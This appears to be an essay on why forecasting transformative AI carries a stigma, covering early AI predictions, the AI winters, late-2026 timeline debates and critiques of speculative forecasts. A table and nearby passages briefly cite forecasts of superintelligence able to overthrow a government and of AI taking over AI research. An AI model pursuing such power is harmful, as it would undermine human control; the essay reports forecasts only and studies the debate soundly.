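# The stigma against forecasting transformative AI: its effect on research, and how speculative forecasts should be judged

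## What transformative AI forecasting is, and how it became disreputable

Transformative AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when, if ever, artificial intelligence (AI) will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer matters to governments deciding how soon to write rules, and to charities and researchers deciding what to work on. Yet for most of the time since AI became a field of research in 1956, many of the people who build AI systems have thought poorly of such forecasting. This is partly because, in the field's first two decades, several of its founders made confident forecasts that failed.

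### What the forecasts are about

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) called AI transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added more concrete tests. AI would probably qualify if it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human labour. It would also qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then remade civilisation. Neither the definition nor these tests require the machine to think or feel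 like a person.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though writers still define it in different ways. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997 and it caught on in the 2000s, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Writers also use "human-level AI" or "high-level machine intelligence" for something close to AGI. A system could be transformative without being AGI, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at much else.

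Looser uses of "transformative" cause confusion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that by 2018 consultants and the White House were already describing AI as transforming business and daily life. A technology can permanently alter one part of life, as nuclear weapons altered war, or spread through a whole economy, as electricity did. The Industrial Revolution was a larger change than either, because economic growth sustained itself from then on and measures of human well-being began to rise sharply. Karnofsky's definition requires change on that scale.

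A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. The best timelines give a probability for each date rather than a single year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people use the word for the time until AI has some capability, until it has some effect on the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. When the survey asked when AI would outperform people at all jobs, a question meant to be logically equivalent, the median respondent gave 120 years.

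All of these forecasts are speculative because they concern something without close precedent, they rest largely on judgement, and nobody can check them soon. Karnofsky associated the question's long horizon, vague concepts and shortage of public analysis with developments that are "nearly impossible to forecast", but still put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. A later note from Open Philanthropy called that view "very contentious".

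Forecasters have three main ways of working, which Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe along with many variants.

- **Expert surveys** collect researchers' own dates or probabilities and combine them. At three AI conferences in 2018, the median respondent gave even odds that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for.
- **Quantitative models** extend measured trends. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and correctly picked 1997 as the year one would overtake Garry Kasparov.
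- **Scenarios** set out, step by step, how a future could unfold. *AI 2027*, from a group called the AI Futures Project, is a well-known example.

### Stigma, disagreement and lack of interest

A topic carries a stigma when people lose standing for taking it up, whatever the quality of their work. Someone who criticizes a forecast of AGI by 2030 because they find its argument weak is disagreeing with the forecast, not stigmatizing the topic. A publication list doesn't show whether a researcher who never writes about AGI fears for their reputation, thinks the prospect too remote to study, or simply prefers other problems, such as improving speech recognition.

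Karnofsky quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, as saying that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng's stated reasons were that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that he did not know how to work on it productively. Karnofsky looked for systematic arguments behind Ng's very long estimate and could not identify any. The comparison also makes the topic sound silly, and a graduate student who heard it might well conclude that working on the topic would hurt their career.

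Lack of interest explains little about the field as a whole. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years. If Brooks is right, something else turned them towards narrower work. It may have been fear of ridicule, but researchers could also have given up because the problem was hard. Brooks blames that difficulty for the failure to reach the goal.

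### The founders' forecasts

AI took shape as a field around a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and some of the earliest researchers expected machines as capable as people within a couple of decades. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) found the original texts of many of their forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, to learn whether people should discount present forecasts because past ones failed.

Some early forecasts were in fact too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics admired. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but thirty years later than he predicted. In the same talk he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, though he gave no date. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem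 of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good was more specific, so his errors are easier to identify. In 1962 he guessed that machines would begin designing better machines in 1978, with explosive results. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years.

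Other forecasts have been exaggerated in the retelling. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and people have quoted the line ever since as a prediction of human-level AI. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant this, because the surrounding passage says people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in some face-to-face services. But the passage gives Muehlhauser's reading only limited support, because Simon was applying the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage, which predicts who will do which job. People can keep a comparative advantage at some tasks even if machines can do all of them.

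In a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable. It misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims Shakey could roam the moon when, according to one historian, it "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Minsky later said that his view at the time was closer to his colleague John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no source for Minsky saying this before 1981, so nobody can be sure what Minsky believed in 1970.

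Not everyone shared this optimism. In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would show intelligence at the adult human level. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 42% said more than 50. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what an IBM computer might eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique. Muehlhauser expected to find it weak but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to it.

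### The winters

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a report on AI research in Britain, and in response the government ended support for the subject in all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser cites. Funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, fell at about the same time. Many historians date the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest decline, from 1973. Russell and Norvig start the disillusion in 1966, when an official American report found no machine translation of general scientific text and no prospect of any. But the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who lived through the period, remembered 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". According to all these histories, most AI researchers had seen by the mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be and had grown wary of predicting it.

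One of them, Drew McDermott, wrote in 1976 that AI had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". The next boom began in the early 1980s, when companies started buying expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of these saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the enthusiasm, senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" as a warning. McDermott, who chaired the panel, urged colleagues to prevent one "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public", but a second winter followed.

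These two busts gave rise to the familiar story that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and been wrong each time. The introduction to a 2006 critique by Peter Kassan in *Skeptic*, for example, complains that computer scientists and futurists had been announcing the imminent arrival of human-level AI for decades. Muehlhauser instead found a single main peak of optimism about human-level AI, between 1956 and 1973. The 1980s boom was mostly about selling narrow programs. A collection of published forecasts that he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolate computing power towards that of the brain and have little to do with expert systems. He also knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005.

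So the argument from repeated false alarms is weaker than it sounds, because there was one big failure and a small number of people made the forecasts in it. Only five of the 65 forecasts in the collection come from the earliest AI scientists, compared with 18 from a close circle of futurists who found one another in the 1990s and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser calls his study non-systematic and warns that people in other circles might have found quite different forecasts. He was also writing for a funder that was making the risks of advanced AI a priority that year.

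The scarcity of forecasts in the decades after 1973 is also hard to interpret. Researchers would have published few forecasts of human-level AI whether they had changed their minds about it or still hoped for it but had learned not to say so.

### Respectability

Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, thought that some of his colleagues had learned this lesson. In 2005 he published an article in *AI Magazine* called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He meant the title as advice to researchers, not as a sceptic's retort. He proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human work that machines could do, which turned an embarrassing subject into something measurable. In a later interview, which readers discuss under *QA with experts on risks from AI 2*, he similarly rephrased a question about human-level AI to ask when AI would do around 80% of jobs at least as well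 as people.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes Nilsson's explanation for the avoidance, in a passage that Ciro Santilli reproduces online. "Concern for 'respectability' has had, I think, a stultifying effect on some AI researchers," Nilsson wrote. He had heard them argue that AI used to be criticised for its "flossiness" and that, having made solid progress, they should not risk their good name. He thought one result was a gradual shift from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence, to "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought.

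Nilsson is describing stigma in the strict sense, since the researchers he overheard were worried about their standing and not about whether human-level AI was possible. But this is one man's impression of "some" colleagues, and he plainly preferred the bolder goal. In 1995 he had given a simpler reason for the turn to narrow programs in the 1970s, which was that building general, intelligent systems was "very hard". Difficulty and embarrassment probably both contributed to the turn, and only first-hand accounts and surveys of attitudes can show how much each mattered.

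Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the AI winter made machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, "a field of pessimism and hopelessness" about progress. He was giving the *Opening Remarks* at a 2023 workshop meant to introduce machine learning researchers to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Computers had been so slow that neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI, could do almost nothing, and researchers came to regard any advance as precious. The pessimism lasted well into the 2010s, when Sutskever kept hearing that this was the year progress would stop, even as neural networks improved at vision, translation and games. To people who had spent their careers getting programs to recognise tiny images of digits, questions about superintelligence seemed "just too crazy, too disconnected from the daily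 reality of ML".

Sutskever thought the attitude had been reasonable in the 1990s and 2000s but had "outlived its usefulness" by the late 2010s. Progress has since become too fast to dismiss, and "AGI is no longer a dirty word".

Sutskever was speaking from memory to an audience he hoped to win over, and he made a common exaggeration. He said the pioneers expected human-level AI in five years, sooner than any forecast Muehlhauser could confirm. Most of what he described is also closer to ingrained pessimism than to stigma. Researchers who expect progress to stop next year will find talk of AGI absurd even if no one threatens their reputations. But the phrase "dirty word" does suggest stigma, because people avoid dirty words in company, and Sutskever assumed his listeners would know what he meant.

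### The range of views in late 2026

By 2026, academics and forecasters were discussing the subject openly. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, reports that *Nature* invited four academics at the university to comment on whether AGI had already arrived. Forecasters were publicly revising their timelines, sometimes by years in a single revision.

One of them was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Early in the year he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible. Part of his evidence was a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had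 doubled within a year, and attributed most of the speedup to the company's own use of AI in research.

The rest concerned mathematics, where AI systems had gone in three years from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving in 88 hours a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. Patel granted that they still showed little sign of asking deep new questions. He argued that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mostly want methods that make training work better and care little for theory. A system that can work through thousands of well-defined problems would be very valuable to them.

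Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in a discussion that Patel published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil traced their disagreement to how much AI systems could speed up progress by improving software alone, with the supply of chips and real-world data fixed. Each improvement would make the systems better at finding the next one, and if that loop ran long enough before fizzling out, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thought the evidence too thin to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the following three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

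Some forecasters expected events sooner than Patel did. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The forecasts are not all about the same event, and several assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Forecaster, November 2026 | What arrives | Forecast |
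|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, on the current path |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 (no probability given) |
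| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Much of the opposition was ordinary disagreement, with reasons that others could examine. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* collects several of these reasons. The writer Ramez Naam argued that AI could still automate only short stretches of the research process, and that each gain in capability would produce a smaller speed-up than the one before. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

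The older tone persisted. In September the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argued that the culture of the San Francisco AI scene amplifies any worry about the technology, and recalled that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 had not arrived when expected. Those are arguments, but he also wrote that the step from the anxiety inside AI companies to talk of human extinction "feels very religious", which is closer to a judgement of the people who take that step.

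Erdil expected that by the end of 2027 AI would beat any video game on Steam, the large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely, and that under either one society needed a plan and did not have one.

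## The case that the low standing is deserved

Critics who think AI forecasting deserves its poor reputation mainly argue that forecasters have not defined what they are predicting, that their probabilities have no sound basis, that their predictions suit people who raise money from AI, and that the discussion distracts from harm AI is already doing. A careful forecaster could meet the objections about definitions and money. But if the objections about probabilities and distraction are right, even a careful forecast of AGI is worthless or harmful.

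### An undefined target

The most detailed version of the complaint about definitions comes from inside the field. Sixteen researchers, some at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, presented *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) at one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

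"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes a trap it calls the Illusion of Consensus, in which people assume that everyone means the same thing by AGI because everyone uses the term. OpenAI, for example, publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports from December 2024, under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI reaches AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

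Supercharging Bad Science is the trap of testing vague ideas with vague experiments. A researcher who hasn't defined "understanding" can read almost any test score as progress towards it, and can present a pattern found by exploring the data as if it confirmed a hypothesis. In a related trap, Generality Debt, researchers call a system "general" without saying whether they mean that it handles many tasks, accepts many kinds of data or copes with situations it never met in training. Someone has to resolve that ambiguity later, when it is harder to do.

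The other traps concern how the field chooses its goals. Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a goal as purely technical when it contains political or ethical judgements, as any definition of intelligence does. In a Goal Lottery, researchers adopt a goal with little merit because of money, fashion or luck. One of the paper's examples is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks, which brings reputation and funding but reveals little about how a system performs in real use. Normalized Exclusion means that experts in other subjects, and the people whom AI affects, have little say in what the field works on. The cost of computing also shuts out most universities.

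The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals instead of one, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. If the field insists on a single goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting people. That is no easier to define than AGI, though the paper points out that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs.

One response is to define AGI better. The paper gives some credit to a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues to grade AI by levels, much as the car industry grades self-driving, and it admits that such efforts might succeed. But it argues that a single unifying goal still crowds out others, and that the words "intelligence" and "general" have such strong associations that even a careful definition will feed hype.

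Both objections are about goals, however, and a forecast isn't a goal. Someone can estimate when machines will be able to do 90% of paid tasks without wanting it to happen and without using the term AGI. Good forecasters already try to follow the advice to be specific, because they know that changing the wording can move an answer by decades, as it did in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The argument therefore counts heavily against an "AGI by 2030" headline with no definition of AGI, but much less against a question with exact terms.

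Defining terms exactly can make a forecast less useful. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition was so weak that the forecast meant little for policy, since exam results did not even show whether AI could replace a worker. Forecasters have to choose between questions that are easy to settle and questions that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor hoped that tests built from real work, and direct forecasts of economic effects, would reduce this trade-off.

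The linguist Emily Bender thinks the confusion begins with the term "AI". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the term lumps together programs for predicting the shapes of proteins, playing chess, translating and answering questions, which creates the illusion of one machine that can learn anything, when "these are all separate systems". That was only partly true when she wrote it in January 2026, because a single language model could already translate, write programs and answer questions.

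### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor's main subject is the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They objected to governments using estimates of it to restrict what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, because a democratic government owes its citizens reasons they can examine. They did not object to such estimates as an academic activity, or as a help to companies making their own plans. They argued that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

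One way to estimate a probability is induction, or reasoning from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. No country has left the euro, so it is harder to choose past cases for estimating the chance that one will, but countries have withdrawn from other agreements and changed currency under pressure. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these helps to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

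Forecasters can also deduce an estimate from a theory of how the world works. This method succeeds with asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and to make further assumptions about how much a brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control at all.

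That leaves subjective judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, tried to persuade one another about existential risks. The experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The expert at the 75th percentile said 12%, at least a hundred times the figure given by the superforecaster at the 25th. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

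A good record on other questions would not show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But it would take about a trillion forecasts to expose this error by comparing their Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

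Suppose a cautious forecaster never gives a probability below ε, while another always gives the true probability. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events their expected Brier scores differ by about ε², so the overall difference is about ε³, while luck makes individual scores vary by far more. The number of forecasts needed to see the difference grows as 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion when ε is 0.01. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, the number grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million for the same ε.

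These figures make the problem look worse than it is because they come from comparing average scores on two different sets of questions, most of which concern events that are not rare. A more direct check would collect a thousand events to which the cautious forecaster had given a 1% chance. Those estimates imply that about ten of the events would happen, but if each had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would. The harder part would be finding a thousand questions that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for the result to matter.

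This problem of very small probabilities hardly affects timelines. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that are not tiny and that differ by far less than a hundredfold. People can also check a timeline after its date has passed, whereas nobody would be alive to check a correct forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting AI milestones, because someone who has predicted several of them well has shown a relevant skill.

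Their criticism of deduction does apply here, since the comparison with the brain is a way to work out when AGI will arrive. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a much older attempt to derive the future from a law. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams took the repeated doubling of coal extraction as evidence for a general "Law of Acceleration", and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more elaborate version of this argument, in which each technology eventually levels off but its successor starts a steeper climb, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating until human and machine intelligence merge in the mid-2040s.

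Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely disputes about how history works, so expertise in neural networks doesn't settle them. They think that people who call the transformation inevitable have the most to prove, since giving it a probability is a weaker claim.

The criticism of induction partly applies to forecasts of transformative AI. Changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution have too few precedents for anyone to calculate how often they happen. But forecasters can extrapolate AI's performance on particular tasks from a long record of measurements. They still need judgement to predict from that performance whether AI will transform society, and their judgements may differ in ways that no measurement would resolve.

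In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) makes the much broader argument that speculation about AGI and superintelligence has no legitimate place in policymaking, because they would be unique events and nobody can calibrate predictions of them against history. This would rule out careful forecasts along with careless ones, as well as the confident belief that AGI is far away, which has no better set of precedents. Anyone who plans for the next twenty years has to assume something about AI, and a government that ignores transformative AI is assuming that it won't arrive in time to matter.

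A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which calls the forecasts unreliable but then says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That is itself an uncertain prediction. The essay partly answers this objection by saying that whoever wants to limit people's freedom must justify it first. That is a reasonable rule for politics, but it doesn't make a late arrival of AGI any more probable or give researchers a reason to avoid the question.

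### Whom the forecasts serve

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that people who say AGI is near attract money and attention, so the public would hear short timelines whether or not the evidence supported them. To show how far the distortion had spread, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a point of runaway technological change, within ten years.

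Taylor also thought the field treated its critics badly. She examined the Twitter replies to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, needed additions before it could reason. In her reading, AI researchers attacked Marcus for seeking credit and avoided his arguments. She was also suspicious of people who had short timelines but kept their reasons secret because, they said, publishing them would help someone build AGI sooner. This secrecy prevented outsiders from checking whether the reasons were good.

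Readers raised several objections. Long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers in 2019, and many researchers feared that more hype would end in another loss of credibility and funding. The pressure therefore ran in both directions, and one reader thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Many people with short timelines worked for nonprofits and had no product to sell, though nonprofits can also raise money by warning of danger. One researcher whom Taylor had quoted complained of missing context, and another reader thought the quarrel with Marcus was simply about his claim to have said things first. Forecasters who keep some of their reasoning secret can still publish probabilities and state roughly how much of the reasoning is private.

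A strong incentive to make a claim gives listeners reason to trust the speaker less and to examine the arguments themselves, but it doesn't make the claim false. Taylor agreed that the bias of people with short timelines didn't show that AGI was far off, and said she would have written a different essay, or none, if the technical arguments that AGI was near had convinced her. She doubted them partly because she thought deep learning could not reason. That was a common view in 2019, but by late 2026 AI systems had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Six years after the essay, a reader who had defended the sceptics conceded that AI's boosters, whatever their motives, had been right that people were underrating it.

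Bias can also arise without a financial motive. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that in AI safety circles, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Surveys of these groups could therefore lean towards dramatic answers even if every respondent is sincere. This applies equally to forecasts of timelines and extinction. Forecasters can partly correct for it by asking a wider range of people and publishing the reasons for each estimate.

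Critics have since extended the charge of self-interest from hopeful predictions to frightening ones. Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, do so in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to Horgan's summary in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they argue that stories of doom imply that AI has extraordinary powers and invite the public to entrust its fate to the companies that make it. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender says that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money".

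Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes an alarming anecdote about GPT-4 that OpenAI included in the model's "system card", a document on training and safety that the company publishes voluntarily. The anecdote left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. Yuval Noah Harari, a popular historian, has repeated it in nearly the same form, which amounts to free advertising for a powerful product. Grba suggests protection from competitors as a further motive, since leading companies sometimes argue that only established firms with strong internal controls should have a licence to build AGI.

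The GPT-4 criticism is fair, because anyone can compare the anecdote with what happened. The general charge is harder to test. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI. A critique from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treated such announcements as a way to "manufacture public trust", and this one may have been. But if hopeful predictions are sales talk, frightening ones are advertising and support for a pause is public relations, nothing a company says about the future could count as sincere.

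The investor Marc Andreessen, who favours faster AI development, makes the same accusation as Bender, who opposes the whole enterprise. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that some of the chief executives who warn about AI want regulation that would shield them from new competitors. These suspicions are a reason to want sources other than company executives, but they do not help predict when AGI will arrive.

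### Attention to present harms

In 2023, Bender and Hanna argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that warnings of AI catastrophe were distracting regulators with imaginary scenarios. Hundreds of industry leaders had signed a statement about "the risk of extinction from AI", and companies had made voluntary promises to the White House that hinted at apocalyptic dangers. Bender and Hanna listed harms that AI was already doing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They asked policymakers to rely on research into such existing harms, especially those done to poor people and to Black and Indigenous families.

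Grba makes a similar complaint about academic research. He says scholars of existential risk would rather contemplate AI than calamities for which there is plenty of data, and that most of them are white men at wealthy Western institutions who pay little attention to people already living in danger. He calls speculation about AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless", because it uses up resources and lends respectability to the industry.

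If this is right, even a sound forecast could be faulted for drawing attention from more urgent matters. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

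The experiments are good evidence that such headlines do not make the public forget present harms. They are weaker evidence about governments and universities, which have limited time and money and may well neglect one problem while working on another. Bender and Hanna were mainly worried about regulators, whom the experiments did not study.

The argument from distraction also depends on a forecast. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, to which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) is a reply, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and discuss "actual risks" instead. That is sensible advice if transformative AI is a century away. But if it has a one-in-five chance of arriving within a few years, it is an urgent problem and justifies some attention, even if other work gets less. Listing present harms, however serious, does not show which forecast is right.

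Bender and Hanna's own view of the future rested partly on claims about what AI could not do, and several of those claims have held up poorly. In 2023 they wrote that language models had no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions with stock phrases. In *AGI*, an April 2025 podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) scoffed at the idea that such models were a few steps from doing actual programming, and dismissed the prospect of AI that automates AI research. By November 2026, AI had made advances in mathematics and, as METR had found, was already speeding up research at Anthropic. It had not fully automated research, but it was developing in a direction they had not expected.

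In January 2026, Bender held that people who see reasoning in a language model are misinterpreting a system that repeatedly outputs likely next words. That claim is about what happens inside the system, and a proof the system writes can be correct whether or not it reasoned. For predicting how AI will change society, its abilities matter more than whether it understands anything. Understanding matters more to another of Bender's concerns, that people trust fluent text because they imagine a mind behind it.

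In the 2025 podcast about the scenario *AI 2027*, Bender and Hanna raised some objections that could be answered, such as the lack of any visible source for an estimate of computing power. But Hanna also said that she didn't want to debate people whose assumptions she found absurd, and Bender agreed, saying "we're gonna ridicule them". Mockery can be a reasonable response to a worthless claim, because a serious reply takes time and may lend the claim respect. Mockery gives forecasters nothing specific to correct, though, and a researcher who hears it may avoid the whole subject, including the parts that deserve careful work.

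## The case that stigma silences researchers

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that machine learning researchers were already avoiding the subject of AGI, largely because it embarrassed them. He was taking part in a Twitter argument about why people build AI despite warnings that it could be dangerous. One participant thought nobody had explained the danger clearly enough, but Bensinger replied that plenty of introductions existed. Another suspected that people resist any argument that their job does harm, which Bensinger thought explained only a small part of the problem. In his view, researchers could have talked about AGI far more than they did without coming close to having to resign, but when one of them changed their mind about it, the others rarely heard.

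### Why researchers keep quiet

Bensinger gave three reasons. AGI sounds weird, and researchers don't want to sound like weird outsiders. Their colleagues may take the news as an attack on the field. And the subject requires habits foreign to most scientists, such as forecasting technology, or dropping a line of research because of where it might lead decades later. People who want AI researchers to think this way often cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on limits to their own experiments with recombinant DNA. Bensinger thought they had to go back to Asilomar because scientists so rarely do anything like it.

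He also saw a conflict in how researchers describe their own work. They want it to sound important, which means talking about where AI is heading, and they want to sound serious, which means not talking about it. He listed seven ways in which they avoid the problem:

- They say nothing and turn their attention elsewhere.
- They turn the conversation to whether "AGI" is the right word.
- They speak of the distant future only vaguely, or mention familiar goals such as curing cancer.
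- They grant that AI will have huge effects "someday", but give no years or probabilities.
- They say that the effects will come gradually, so nothing will resemble science fiction.
- They say that thinking about the future isn't a scientist's job.
- They call it irresponsible even to raise the subject.

The best evidence of stigma is Bensinger's report that researchers usually treated an argument for any date as irresponsible speculation, even an argument that AGI was more than 100 years off. Nobody weighed the costs and benefits of discussing it. He called this "a miasma of unrespectability". Had researchers instead argued that AGI was at least a century away and that discussion could therefore wait, others could have challenged their reasons. If his description is accurate, even a sceptic who published a careful case for a distant date would lose standing.

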